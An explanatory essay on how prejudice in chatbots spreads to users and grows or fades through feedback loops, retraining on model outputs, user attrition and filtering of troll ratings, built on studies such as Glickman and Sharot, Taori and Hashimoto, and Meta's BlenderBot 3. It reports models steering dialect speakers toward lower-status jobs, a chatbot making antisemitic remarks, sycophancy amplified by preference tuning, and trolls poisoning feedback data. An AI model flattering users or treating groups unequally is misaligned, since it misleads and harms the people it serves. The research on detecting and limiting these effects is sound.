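Users would probably miss the same stereotypes that paid raters miss. Someone who reads a slur can click the thumbs down, but a jobseeker who writes in African American English and is advised to become a cook doesn't see that the same question in Standard American English would have produced "economist". The ratings may even make the problem worse. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites a finding that reward models often score texts in African American English lower and steer conversations towards the English of white Americans.

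### Later tests of dialect

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets with Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a mini version of GPT-4. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, rudeness and laziness. The researchers measured the gap between the dialects with

d = average difference in scores ÷ standard deviation of the differences

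By convention, an effect size (d) of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. When the models rated each tweet separately, they rated the standard version as more articulate, with d between 0.59 and 0.69. The difference in their ratings for determination was negligible.

The gaps mostly grew when the models saw both versions together. In DeepSeek-V3, d rose by an average of 52%. People who use AI to choose between applicants often show it several at once, so a developer who tests one applicant at a time could underestimate the bias in the product.

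Stating the dialect in the side-by-side test increased the bias further in DeepSeek-V3 and the GPT model. That seems to contradict the earlier finding by Hofmann and colleagues that models gave more favorable answers about a group when the prompt named it. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models, including GPT-5 Mini, on seven dialects such as Bavarian and Alemannic. All ten linked dialect speakers to negative traits. Here too, stating that someone writes in dialect increased the bias, and it did so more than showing a text in the dialect. Germans tend to regard dialect speakers as friendly, but the models linked them to words for unfriendliness.

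The results are compatible if safety training has concentrated on race. Hofmann and colleagues' prompts named Black people, whereas the later prompts named a way of speaking, which developers may not have thought to protect. However, the label slightly reduced the bias when Llama and DeepSeek-V3 rated the tweets one at a time.

### How an AI's bias spreads to people

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) traces a bias from people to an AI system and then to other people, in experiments with 1,401 participants in total. The main experiment began with a harmless bias.

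Fifty people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each set was more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. Glickman and Sharot then trained an image-recognition program on the 5,000 answers. When they tested it on new faces, it chose "more sad" 65% of the time.

The program exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. When Glickman and Sharot gave the program correct answers with a 3-point bias added, its bias stayed at 3 points. When they gave it random answers of which 53% were "more sad", it chose "more sad" every time. Because the random answers contained no other pattern to learn, its best guess was always the slightly more common answer. A model that has no useful information about an individual tenant could exaggerate a small difference between groups for the same reason.

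New participants then judged 300 sets of faces. Each time, they gave their own answer, saw the program's answer and could then change theirs. Glickman and Sharot varied whose answers people saw and whose they thought they saw, with 50 people in each condition. The percentages below are the share of "more sad" answers people gave before seeing the other answer.

| Whose answers people saw | Whose they believed they were | First block | Last block |
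|---|---|---|---|
| The program's | An AI's | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| The program's | A person's | 50.5% | 55.3% |
| Other people's | An AI's | 49.0% | 54.6% |
| Other people's | A person's | No significant increase | No significant increase |

In the first condition, people averaged 49.9% before using the program and 56.3% while using it, a large effect (d = 0.84). They answered before the program did each time, so they weren't simply copying it. Both the program's stronger bias and people's belief that it was an AI contributed to the change.

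In a second experiment, 120 people watched moving dots and estimated what percentage moved to the right. One algorithm overestimated this by about 25 points. While people used it, their own average overestimate rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points, a small effect (d = 0.28). In a follow-up where 50 people used only the biased algorithm, the effect was larger (d = 0.72) and grew with practice. People thought an accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two had influenced them equally.

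The third experiment came closer to testing prejudice than the ones with faces and dots. Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, produced white men in 85% of its pictures of financial managers. One hundred people repeatedly looked at photographs of six people of different races and genders and chose the one most likely to be a financial manager. Between two rounds of this task, they saw the generated pictures, three at a time for 1.5 seconds. They chose white men 32.4% of the time in the first round and 38.2% in the second. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the share fell slightly, from 28.4% to 27.3%. The difference between the groups was close to a medium effect (d = 0.46).

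These experiments show that each step can happen, at least in a laboratory. But the picture experiment measured an association between race, gender and a job, not whether people disliked anyone. The three main experiments also make it plausible that a chatbot's prejudice against Muslims or gay people would spread to its users, but they didn't test this directly because they didn't cover religion or sexual orientation.

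They also don't show whether people keep the bias after they stop using the AI. Participants judged the faces while still working with the program, and chose the financial managers soon after seeing the pictures. Glickman and Sharot leave persistence to further research and suggest that it may depend on how long people use the system and how noticeable the bias is. To find out, researchers would have to test participants again weeks later, without the AI. Even a short-lived effect could matter for a self-learning system, because users often rate an answer soon after reading it, when its influence may be strongest.

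### Unequal decisions without changed beliefs

The landlord might ask Yusuf for a larger deposit simply because the chatbot advised it, without believing anything new about Muslims. In the faces experiment, people changed their answer 33% of the time when they disagreed with an AI, compared with 11% when they disagreed with a person. They kept their own answer in most cases, so a human decision-maker provides some protection, but less than one might hope.

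If an AI makes decisions alone, no reader is there to object to them. Hirsch and colleagues had models act as scheduling agents that chose between transgender and other patients for medical appointments. Bui and colleagues had models recommend two writers, one of them a dialect speaker, for different jobs, such as psychiatrist and farmworker. Llama 3.1 70B consistently recommended the dialect speaker for jobs that require less education. Users who get such decisions see only their own result, so they are unlikely to complain.

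Unequal decisions need a different test from changed beliefs. Researchers can measure unequal decisions by sending the same application under different names or in different dialects. A survey of landlords' opinions could miss such decisions, because it could show no change in prejudice even while their Muslim tenants were paying more.

### When the targeted users leave

A biased answer can also affect the people it is about. They may stop using the system, ask it fewer personal questions, or write in a way that hides who they are. Someone who speaks African American English might switch to Standard American English to get better answers. The company's usage figures would not show this change, because the person would still be using the system.

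There are good reasons to expect such reactions. *Dialect vs Demographics* cites studies in which models distorted the feelings expressed in African American English and failed to give suitable replies. It also cites evidence that automated safety systems disproportionately flag the dialect as harmful. Someone who writes in the dialect could therefore get both a worse answer and a warning for the same message.

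But people who get bad service don't necessarily leave. They might stay because their employer requires the product, or because every alternative is just as bad. To find out, a company would have to compare how long different groups of users stay, and check whether they leave sooner after a stereotyped answer. That would require knowing or guessing users' religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation, which many of them would rightly object to. If users leave, the system also loses their ratings and corrections.

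### When an AI improves people's judgment

The influence can also be beneficial. When people in the dots experiment used an accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points (d = 0.32), although they again answered before seeing its estimate. In a follow-up with 50 people who used only the accurate algorithm, the average error fell by 3.6 points, and accuracy kept improving with practice. Glickman and Sharot conclude that less biased AI systems might make people less biased too.

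A chatbot could do something similar for the landlord who believes that Muslim tenants never pay on time. It could point out that one late payer is little evidence about other tenants, and suggest checking each applicant's references. This would work best for the part of a prejudice that is a factual mistake, because the dots had a correct answer that the algorithm could show people repeatedly. Dislike of a group isn't an error in an estimate, and the experiment doesn't show whether accurate information would reduce it.

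## When repeated retraining strengthens a bias and when it does not

If a chatbot's answers make its users slightly more biased, and the users' messages and ratings help train the next version, the bias can grow with every round, settle at a slightly higher level, stay where it is or fade. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that biases compound from one model to the next because biased outputs shape people's decisions and the results flow back into the training data. Each of these steps can happen, but compounding is not inevitable.

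### A toy model of the loop

The following model is only an illustration. Suppose a developer retrains a chatbot in rounds, and a share b of its answers about some group carry a stereotype. In each round, a share h of the training data is fresh and comes from people, and the stereotype appears in a share b0 of these data. The rest of the data are the chatbot's own earlier answers. The model and its users together multiply the stereotype's share in these by a factor g, for instance because stereotyped answers get more thumbs up and the developer keeps the popular ones. Then

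b(next) = h × b0 + (1 − h) × g × b

Let b0 be 5% and g be 1.2, and let the chatbot start at 5%. If half of the data are fresh, the next value is 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 1.2 × 5%, or 5.5%. Repeating the calculation gives these results:

| Share of fresh human data (h) | Bias after 5 rounds | Bias after 20 rounds | Where it settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.2% | 6.25% | 6.25% |
| 20% | 8.7% | 16.2% | 25% |
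| 10% | 10.3% | 46.2% | It keeps growing until it nears its ceiling |

The bias levels off when fresh data dilute it as fast as the loop adds to it. This can happen only if (1 − h) × g is less than 1, where h is the share of the data that is fresh and g is the factor by which the loop multiplies the bias in each round of retraining. If g is 1.2, more than a sixth of the data must be fresh.

With 20% or 10% fresh data, the bias rises by roughly a percentage point per round at first, which a developer who compared each version only with the previous one could easily miss. The time available to catch it depends on how often the product is retrained. Cursor's coding model goes through a round in about five hours, so twenty rounds would take just over four days.

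If g is exactly 1, the bias stays at 5% however little fresh data there is. If g is 0.8 and a fifth of the data is fresh, the bias falls to 2.8%. Repeated retraining therefore strengthens a bias only if something in the loop favours it.

The model leaves out a lot. In reality, g would change from round to round, and b0 might not stay at 5%. In Glickman and Sharot's experiments, interacting with a biased program shifted people's own judgments, so the "fresh" data could become more biased as more people use the chatbot. Some of that data will also be text that people wrote with a chatbot's help.

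### When a model copies the bias in its data

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives a condition under which a bias stays within limits. In its setting, people use a model to label pictures or complete sentences and post the results online, where the developer collects them to retrain the model. Each round adds m new examples from people and k from the current model to the dataset, and the old examples are kept.

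Suppose a dataset contains pictures of women who work in health care. Two thirds are nurses and one third are doctors, but nothing in the pictures shows which is which. A model that always gives the most probable label will call all of them nurses. If these labels go into the next dataset, the share of nurses in it rises. A model that samples, labelling a random two thirds as nurses, mislabels many individuals but leaves the overall share unchanged.

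Taori and Hashimoto call a training method consistently calibrated if the bias in the model's outputs differs from the bias in its training data by no more than a small amount δ, on average. This has to hold however the examples are labelled, because the labels change as the loop runs. They prove that the model's bias then never differs from the bias in the original human data by more than

(m + k) / m × δ

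If δ is 1 percentage point and the model supplies half of the new examples, the limit is 2 points, no matter how many rounds follow. If the model supplies 80%, the limit is 5 points.

The toy model helps explain why there is a limit. Suppose the chatbot adds a fixed δ to the bias in each round instead of multiplying it by g. The further the bias rises above the human level, the more each batch of fresh data lowers it, until the two effects cancel. The chatbot's bias then settles δ/h above the human level, which is the same limit, since h is m / (m + k). Multiplying by 1.2 is more dangerous because the amount it adds grows with the bias, from 1 point when the bias is 5% to 10 points when it is 50%.

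The proof assumes that δ doesn't grow as the dataset gets larger, and that people keep supplying the same mix of pictures or prompts. The second assumption is reasonable for holiday photographs but more doubtful for a chatbot, whose users may ask different questions once they have seen its answers.

Taori and Hashimoto then ran the loop on three tasks. In the results below, the model supplied 80% of the new examples in each round.

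| Task | What they measured | First model | Last model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling pictures, half of which show dogs | Share labelled "dog" | About 50% | 0.8 points higher after 90 rounds |
| Describing people in activities where about 70% are women | Share labelled female | 90% | 97% after 16 rounds |
| Completing sentences by sampling | Quotation marks per text | 0.4 | 0.6 after 13 rounds |
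| Completing sentences by searching for the most probable text | Quotation marks per text | 2.5 | 5.7 after 13 rounds |

The share of dog labels hardly changed because the model had reproduced it accurately from the start. In the activity pictures, most of the exaggeration came from the first training, before there was any feedback, and the loop then removed most of the remaining male labels. Activities with a male majority shifted further towards men, so both stereotypes grew at once. More human labels slowed this only a little. When people supplied half of the new labels, the share labelled female still reached 95%.

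The quotation marks are a sign of repetitive text. With the search method, their number increased by more than the theoretical limit, which Taori and Hashimoto had calculated from the first model's δ alone. A developer therefore can't measure calibration once and rely on the formula afterwards.

Amplification can also make something rarer. About 23% of the sentences in the text dataset were toxic, but the first model wrote toxic endings only 14.5% of the time, and this fell to 11.5% after 13 rounds of the search method. Likewise, a chatbot that always gives the most common answer to a question would drop a stereotype that 5% of people express in reply, but would always repeat one that 70% express, as in the earlier example of the trolls and the Jains.

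### Evidence against routine amplification

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models strengthen their own tendencies when they learn from their own outputs. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. They used Qwen3 and Llama 3 models, which are much newer than GPT-2, the model in Taori and Hashimoto's text experiment.

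The researchers trained a model on a small set of examples that showed one of seven traits: sycophancy, contempt for humanity, hopelessness, a superstitious belief in luck, a gushing mystical tone, pessimism about Nvidia's shares, and misalignment (such as advice to put a whole bonus into one start-up). They had this model write new examples, trained a fresh copy of the original model on them, had that copy write the next set, and so on. Another AI model scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a run as amplification if the score in the fourth round or later was at least 15 points higher than the first trained model's.

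These runs used no fresh human data, so h in the toy model was zero. The traits mostly persisted or faded, whereas a g consistently above 1 would have made them grow without limit. In one run, the mystical tone stayed roughly constant for 20 rounds.

When the training examples were chat replies, the exceptions often disappeared after small changes to the setup. The belief in luck grew when the first set had 24 examples, but with 26 it nearly disappeared by the sixth round. Roe and colleagues repeated the 24-example run ten times with different random numbers, starting from the same first model, and the belief never grew again. Sycophancy grew again in five of ten repeats, but in none when they also retrained the first model.

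Three of the traits were also tested with free-form documents, to imitate a model that learns from web pages written by earlier models. Only 12 of 270 trials amplified the trait. Small changes to the settings didn't always remove the amplification in these cases, so it may be less accidental than the amplification with chat replies. In both kinds of training, models usually became less coherent as the trait grew. For example, the model with the strongest luck trait was mostly repeating lucky emojis by the end, and users would presumably notice that.

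Preference tuning, by contrast, reliably strengthened traits over a wide range of settings when each round continued from the previous round's weights. In some runs the traits reached an extreme. The preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original model, as if users always liked the newer version better. The models' sentences got shorter, but most of their answers still made sense. Preference tuning was the only method in the study that could make a model much more biased while the model still seemed to work.

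Whether repeated retraining strengthens a trait depends on what the model is trained to do. A model that imitates its predecessor's texts has a fixed target and usually falls a little short of it, whereas training a model to prefer the latest answers to the original ones pushes it in the same direction every round. Restarting from the original model in each round mostly prevented the trait from growing. This failed only when a large dataset was combined with a constant learning rate, and even then the trait stopped growing after the second round.

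A company that trains on thumbs-up ratings and builds each version on the previous one is closer to this last experiment than to the reassuring ones. Roe and colleagues suggest that sycophancy could plausibly grow this way, since users may consistently prefer agreement. But real users don't prefer the newer answer every time, so the experiment probably exaggerates the effect.

None of the seven traits was an ethnic or religious stereotype. The closest was contempt for humanity, which applies to everybody. The traits are also easy to see in answers to general questions, and the test used only 12 questions per trait. A stereotype about Sikhs appears when Sikhs come up, so it could grow for many rounds without affecting the score on a test like this.

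### Studies in which bias did grow

Earlier results with GPT-2 looked worse. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained it on 1,518 American news articles, a third each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. They had the model continue passages from these articles, trained it on the continuations, and repeated this for ten rounds. A separate program classified the political leaning of the texts.

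GPT-2 already leaned to the right before any of this training, with 46.8% of its articles counted as right-leaning. That share rose to 53.7% after training on the balanced human articles and to 67.6% by the sixth round of training on its own texts, then stabilised. The centrist share stayed at about 35%, so almost no left-leaning articles remained.

Wang and colleagues' setup made the bias more likely to grow. They generated text without random sampling, which favours the most likely wording, and added no new articles after the start. One of their countermeasures stopped the growth when the first training set was balanced, but not when it contained only centrist articles. In the 2025 version of their paper, they report that the bias kept growing even when they prevented model collapse, the general loss of quality and variety in models that learn from model-written text. A developer therefore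 can't conclude that the bias is stable just because quality hasn't declined.

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested the stereotyped association between gender and occupation. They used a small Qwen model and about 28,000 professional biographies, split equally among 28 occupations. After each round of retraining, they measured how often the model recognised the right occupation for men and for women. Their gap score averages the squared differences between the two rates, so 0 means equal performance.

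In some runs, the model completed biographies from a human-written opening, so about half of the text was still written by humans. In others, it was given three examples and wrote whole biographies. Each round of retraining started from either the previous round's model or the original one.

| How they trained the model | Gap before feedback | After 1 round | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued, completing biographies | 13.2 | 15.8 | 19.4 |
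| Continued, writing whole biographies | 13.2 | 16.4 | 13.5 |
| Restarted, completing biographies | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.9 |
| Restarted, writing whole biographies | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.9 |

The gap widened with and without restarts, so Proskurina and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to the biased texts the model had written. In the first row, the model did almost as well on a general knowledge test after one round as before, so testing only its ability would not have revealed the change.

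The results are more mixed than the phrase "fairness collapse" suggests. In the second row, the gap rose to 18.8 and then fell almost to its starting value. By then the model's score on the knowledge test had dropped from 42% to 25%, the score expected from guessing, so it may have lost the stereotype along with much else it had learned. The tests also gave conflicting results. In the first row, the share of pairs in which the model chose the stereotyped sentence over its counterpart fell from 57.8% to 55.6%, while a third measure of bias doubled.

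### Why restarting helps in some studies and not in others

Restarting training in every round mostly prevented the bias from growing in Roe and colleagues' preference tuning, but not in the study of biographies. Taori and Hashimoto also retrained their picture model from scratch in every round, and it still labelled nearly everyone female.

These results may differ because a restart removes only what the model has learned since the original version. Roe and colleagues studied traits that the original models lacked, such as effusive language about the cosmos, so each restart pulled the trait back towards zero. The model in the study of biographies already had a gap of 10.3 before training on biographies, and GPT-2 already leaned to the right. Each restart from such a model restores the bias, and the biased texts from the previous round add to it.

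*Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* compares successive models to human culture, in which each generation learns from the last. According to Roe and colleagues, the paper proves that biases already present in a model's starting assumptions will grow when models learn from each other in this way. But the paper's experiment concerned answer length, and Roe and colleagues' own results show that real training can depart from the theory.

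If the explanation is right, restarting would work well against a prejudice that a chatbot had recently learned from trolls. It would do less to reduce GPT-3's association of Muslims with violence, which researchers found before any user had rated the model's answers. The most important gap in the evidence is that nobody has yet run these experiments on religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation.

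### When badly served users leave

A bias can also grow because the people who would correct it stop using the system. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, describe the size of each group of users with a simple rule:

users next round = users now × share who stay + newcomers

Suppose a chatbot gains 950 majority users and 50 minority users in every round. If 90% of both groups stay each time, the minority settles at 5% of all users. If only 70% of minority users stay because they get worse answers, the minority settles at 1.7%. The next model learns from fewer of their messages and probably serves them worse. If only half of them stay as a result, their share falls to 1%.

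The usual training method makes this more likely because it minimises the average error over all users, and a small group contributes little to the average. In one simulation, Hashimoto and colleagues started with two groups of equal size that got equally good results. Random variation gave one group slightly fewer users, and training then favoured the other. After 500 rounds, the data contained almost nobody from the smaller group.

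They also tested a program that suggests the next word as people type. They trained versions of it on tweets, with the share in African American English ranging from 10% to 90%. Crowd workers used it to copy out tweets in one of the two dialects, then said how satisfied they were and whether they would keep using it. The researchers collected 1,000 responses and simulated what would happen over time.

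The proposed remedy changes what the training minimises, ignoring examples with errors below a threshold and giving extra weight to the largest errors. The developer doesn't need to know who belongs to which group. For the African American English tweets, this raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share of workers who would stay from 70% to 85%, with only a slight decline for the other dialect. The workers didn't necessarily speak the dialect they were copying, and nobody observed them leaving a real product.

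The remedy has a serious weakness in a system that learns from the public, because it gives extra weight to whichever group the model serves worst. Hashimoto and colleagues point out that an adversary can easily create data that look like such a group. A few hundred trolls whose racist messages the model predicts badly would get the same weight as a few hundred speakers of a neglected dialect.

A company also has to know why users leave. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) compares four fairness rules in simulations. When users left because the system wrongly rejected them, giving qualified people in both groups the same chance of acceptance was better at retaining both groups. When users left because of overall errors, none of the four rules kept the groups' shares stable.

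Users can lose influence over a system even if they keep using it. Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, simulated 20 rounds of film recommendations from real ratings, a quarter of which came from women. In each round, the simulated users accepted some of the recommendations, which then became part of their profiles. Women's profiles drifted further from their original tastes than men's did, towards the average of all users, which mostly reflected men. This happened even though the women's real tastes hadn't changed. A chatbot's record of what its minority users like could drift in the same way if those users mostly choose among answers that suit the majority.

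### Loops that reduce a bias

Pagan and colleagues distinguish five kinds of feedback loop by the part of the process that a decision changes.

| Kind of loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who uses the system or applies | Non-native speakers give up on a voice assistant |
| Individual | The person's own opinions or abilities | News recommendations shift a reader's views |
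| Feature | What the system can observe about the person | A repaid loan raises a credit score |
| Outcome | What happens to the person afterwards | A higher interest rate makes a borrower more likely to default |
| ML model | Which data train the next model | A hiring program learns only about the people it hired |

The simulations of these loops used a recommender system with 1,000 users in two groups. In the sampling loop, users who didn't get a recommendation left, and newcomers tended to come from whichever group was larger. The group with less interest in the recommended item shrank from 504 users to 89 and stayed there.

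The feature loop had the opposite effect. The system initially underestimated one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the error disappeared as its recommendations produced new and accurate information about what these users liked. This worked because the information came from the people the system had misjudged. A tenancy system that recorded whether each tenant paid on time might correct a prejudice about Muslim tenants in the same way, but a chatbot that learns only from landlords' ratings would not.

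Even accurate records can mislead if there is an outcome loop. A larger deposit could leave Yusuf short of money in his first month, and he might then pay his rent late. The record of the late payment would be accurate, but it would seem to confirm the stereotype that led to the larger deposit.

Engineers call a loop positive if it reinforces its input and negative if it dampens it, whether or not the result is desirable. Pagan and colleagues think it is more useful to ask where a loop settles, because a positive loop can be stable. In the toy model with half fresh data, for example, the loop reinforces the stereotype in every round, but the bias levels off at 6.25%.

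### When each audience trains its own chatbot

In the cases so far, all users have shared one system. If people with different views choose different chatbots, each chatbot learns from a one-sided audience. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) studied this with American political opinions, drawing on an earlier experiment with 1,884 people. In that experiment, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even when they were paid for accurate answers.

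To test how such audiences could change a model, the researchers preference-tuned two copies of the same model on simulated feedback based on real opinion surveys. The simulated users were 90% Democrats for one copy and 90% Republicans for the other. The researchers then asked both copies 160 new questions on which the parties disagree strongly. They ran this experiment five times for each of three models.

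| Model | Questions on which the two copies chose different answers |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 12.1% |

On average, the answers differed in the expected political direction in every run. The effect could also reach topics that the feedback hadn't covered. When the researchers left a whole subject out of the feedback, such as culture, identity and immigration, the two Qwen copies still disagreed on about 40% of the questions about the omitted subjects. The other two models were less consistent. If prejudice spreads in the same way, an audience could make a chatbot more hostile to immigrants without rating any answers about them.

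These percentages come from a stress test. Real audiences are less one-sided than 90 to 10, and with gentler tuning the Qwen and Mistral copies disagreed on less than 4% of the questions. Some of the disagreement may also be due to chance, since the researchers didn't check how often copies trained on the same mix of users would disagree.

Törnberg and colleagues simulated 5,000 users and four models that started out nearly alike. Users preferred the model closest to their politics, and each model moved towards the politics of its own users. Small initial differences could grow into large, lasting ones, depending on how strongly users cared about political fit and how strongly the models responded to feedback. Some realistic values of these two factors produced large, lasting differences, and others did not.

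In another small test, with one run per condition on a single model, the researchers replaced increasing shares of each copy's feedback with feedback pooled from the whole population. The copies' disagreement fell from 31.9% with separate feedback to 16.9% when half of it was pooled and 3.8% when all of it was. Pooling looks like a promising way to keep chatbots from diverging, although competing companies would have to cooperate.

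But low disagreement between two chatbots doesn't show how they treat minorities, because chatbots with the same prejudice agree with each other. Suppose chatbot A has 1,000 raters, of whom 400 belong to a religious minority, and chatbot B has 9,000, of whom 100 do. The raters compare the wedding joke from the earlier example, which 60% of the majority and 5% of the minority like, with a neutral answer that half of each group likes. On chatbot A alone, the minority has enough votes to reject the joke, which gets 38%. When the ratings are pooled, the minority is only 5% of raters, so the joke gets 57% and wins on both chatbots.

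Törnberg and colleagues acknowledge that any shared target for training depends on whose preferences define it, and that someone has to decide when a minority's claims should prevail over what most people prefer. A developer who pools feedback would still need to look at the minority's ratings separately.

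## Choosing which users and messages to learn from

Developers can screen users' messages and ratings before training on them, leaving some out or giving some more weight than others. Meta has published an unusually full record of trying this. It released BlenderBot 3 to the public in 2022 partly to study how a chatbot could learn from its users without learning from trolls.

### BlenderBot 3 meets the public

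Because Meta planned to retrain BlenderBot 3 in large batches, its researchers had time to decide what to keep. Users, who had to be adults in the United States, could give any message a thumbs up or thumbs down. After a thumbs down, they could pick a reason from a menu, marking the message as off topic, nonsensical or incorrect, rude or inappropriate, spam, or something else. A developer can't tell from a thumbs down alone whether a reply insulted Sikhs or got the date of a film wrong.

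According to Shuster and colleagues, BlenderBot 3 used a safety classifier (a model that labels text as safe or unsafe) and a list of keywords to check the user's messages, as well as each reply before the user saw it. If either check flagged the text, BlenderBot 3 changed the subject.

Meta's chatbot still made offensive remarks within days. CNN's *It didn’t take long for Meta’s new chatbot to say something offensive* mentions reports of antisemitic ones. Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's fundamental AI research, responded in a note added to Shuster and colleagues' launch announcement that users had flagged 0.11% of 260,000 messages as inappropriate. That is roughly 290 messages, but only a quarter of the participants had given any feedback.

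For *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) collected 353,000 conversations between the public and a chatbot, along with 155,000 pieces of feedback. About 30% of participants tried to provoke the chatbot or sent it toxic messages. In the detailed analysis, a conversation counted as adversarial if the safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, so a conversation containing a single politely worded prejudice would usually have counted as standard.

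Crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) judged about 10% of the human messages to be inappropriate, compared with 1% of the chatbot's, so training the chatbot to copy its users was a bad idea. When the researchers added all the human messages to the training data of a smaller version of the model, its quality score fell from about 83% to 79%.

### Removing suspicious messages and suspicious users

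*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) introduces SafetyMix, a test for comparing ways to pick out trolls. A small classifier has to learn to tell safe messages from unsafe ones using 200 examples labelled by simulated users, about ten each. Half of the users are helpers, who label everything correctly. The other half are trolls, who mislabel 80% of their messages in the main test. The researchers then measure the classifier's error rate on 1,000 correctly labelled messages, giving the safe and unsafe ones equal weight.

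The method for removing suspicious messages has four steps:

1. Split the training messages into several parts.
2. For each part, train a model on the other parts and have it predict the labels in the part it hasn't seen.
3. Remove every message whose label differs from the prediction.
4. Train the final classifier on what is left.

To remove suspicious users, the developer makes the same predictions but counts how often each user's labels differ from them. If the threshold is 50% and a user's labels differ on seven messages out of ten, the developer removes all ten, including any the user labeled honestly. The combined method removes the users above the threshold and then removes individual suspicious messages from everyone else. If two of a user's ten labels were suspicious, the other eight messages would stay.

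Ju and colleagues also tried a softer method, which gives each message the score

α × trust in this message + (1 − α) × average trust in the user's other messages

Trust is the probability that the prediction model gave to the user's label. With α at 0.5, a message with a trust of 0.8 scores 0.5 if the user's other messages average 0.2. The developer removes messages that score below a cut-off.

| Method | Error with helpers only | Error when half the users mislabel messages | Error when half the users send only hateful text and mark it safe |
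|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Removing suspicious messages | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Removing suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Removing both | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Softer scoring | 4% | 15% | 30% |
| Perfect detection | 4% | 8% | 5% |

The combined method detected ordinary trolls almost perfectly and kept the error between 8% and 12% against four other kinds. Ju and colleagues conclude that trolls tend to be repeat offenders, so a user's other messages contain useful evidence. But the method also discards a lot of good data. Only 54% of the messages it removed in the main test should have been removed.

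None of the filters beat ordinary training against the users in the last column, whom Ju and colleagues call gaslight trolls. These users write unsafe messages that are hard to recognise, for instance because they contain no swear words, and label all of them safe. One method not in the table, which blends the users' labels with the model's own predictions during training, matched ordinary training at 21%.

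Ju and colleagues suggest that the filters fail because the data contain no examples of such messages with the right label. That doesn't fully explain the worst result, in which removing suspicious users caught 63% of the gaslight trolls' messages and discarded no honest ones, yet the error rose to 38%. With only 200 training messages, some of these numbers may be unstable.

### Why sincere prejudice is hard to filter

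A landlord's message that "Muslim tenants never pay on time" closely resembles one from a gaslight troll. It contains no slur, and the landlord thinks it is acceptable. The landlord isn't trying to trick anyone, but the filter's only inputs are the text and the approval.

The problem gets worse when many users share the prejudice, because the filters compare each label with what the other users' labels predict. Suppose 80% of the people who rate such remarks call them acceptable. A model trained on their ratings will predict "acceptable", and the filter will misclassify the other 20%, who probably include most of the Muslim raters, as trolls and remove their ratings.

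The comparison is limited because gaslight trolls made up half of the users in the test and wrote only unsafe messages, whereas a prejudiced landlord mostly asks about boilers and contracts. The landlord therefore does less damage, but the landlord's sensible questions lead to a high trust score, which makes the occasional prejudiced remark harder to catch.

Filtering out prejudices that users share requires a standard that doesn't come from those users. Ju and colleagues used one when they moved from simulated users to 527 real messages from conversations with BlenderBot 3. The users hadn't labelled these messages, so the researchers scored them with a safety classifier trained on other people's labels. Taking each user's other messages into account again improved detection. But a filter that relies on outside labels can catch only the prejudices that the labellers recognise.

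### From BlenderBot 3x to later systems

Meta then trained a new version, BlenderBot 3x, on the public's conversations. Labels from paid crowdworkers helped more than troll detection. A reward model trained only on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings agreed with crowdworkers' unanimous judgments 80.7% of the time. Removing suspicious users raised this to 82.0%. Training on crowdworkers' labels instead gave 88.8%, and using both gave 89.2%.

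The crowdworkers' judgments weren't fully reliable either. Users had flagged some messages as inappropriate, and the crowdworkers judged 46% of these to be good. Some of the flags presumably came from trolls or from people who tapped the wrong button. Others may have come from users who recognised an insult to their group that the crowdworkers missed, and a filter based on the crowdworkers' judgments would discard those flags.

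For the full-size model, Xu, Ju and colleagues used the reward model and an improved safety classifier to sort the chatbot's past replies into good and bad. They discarded good replies to users who had written anything unsafe. Training made the remaining good replies more likely. For each word in a bad reply, training pushed the model towards another word it might have used there.

After three rounds of this, crowdworkers rated 94.4% of the new model's replies as good, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3. The share of inappropriate replies fell from 1.3% to 0.4%. These results come from 213 conversations that the researchers selected as safe, so they don't show how the model would respond to a user who goaded it. The crowdworkers also had no category for stereotypes, so a polite reply that steered a Muslim tenant towards a larger deposit could have counted as good.

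The project became more a public source of data than a product, and Meta released the conversations for other researchers. Two members of the team, Jing Xu and Jason Weston, returned to the idea in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025). This time the researchers used people's stored conversations with ChatGPT, so there was no live feedback loop. When a user had asked for changes, a Llama model rewrote the answer, and preference tuning taught the model to prefer the rewrite. The model also received a short profile of each user's tastes, based on that person's past conversations.

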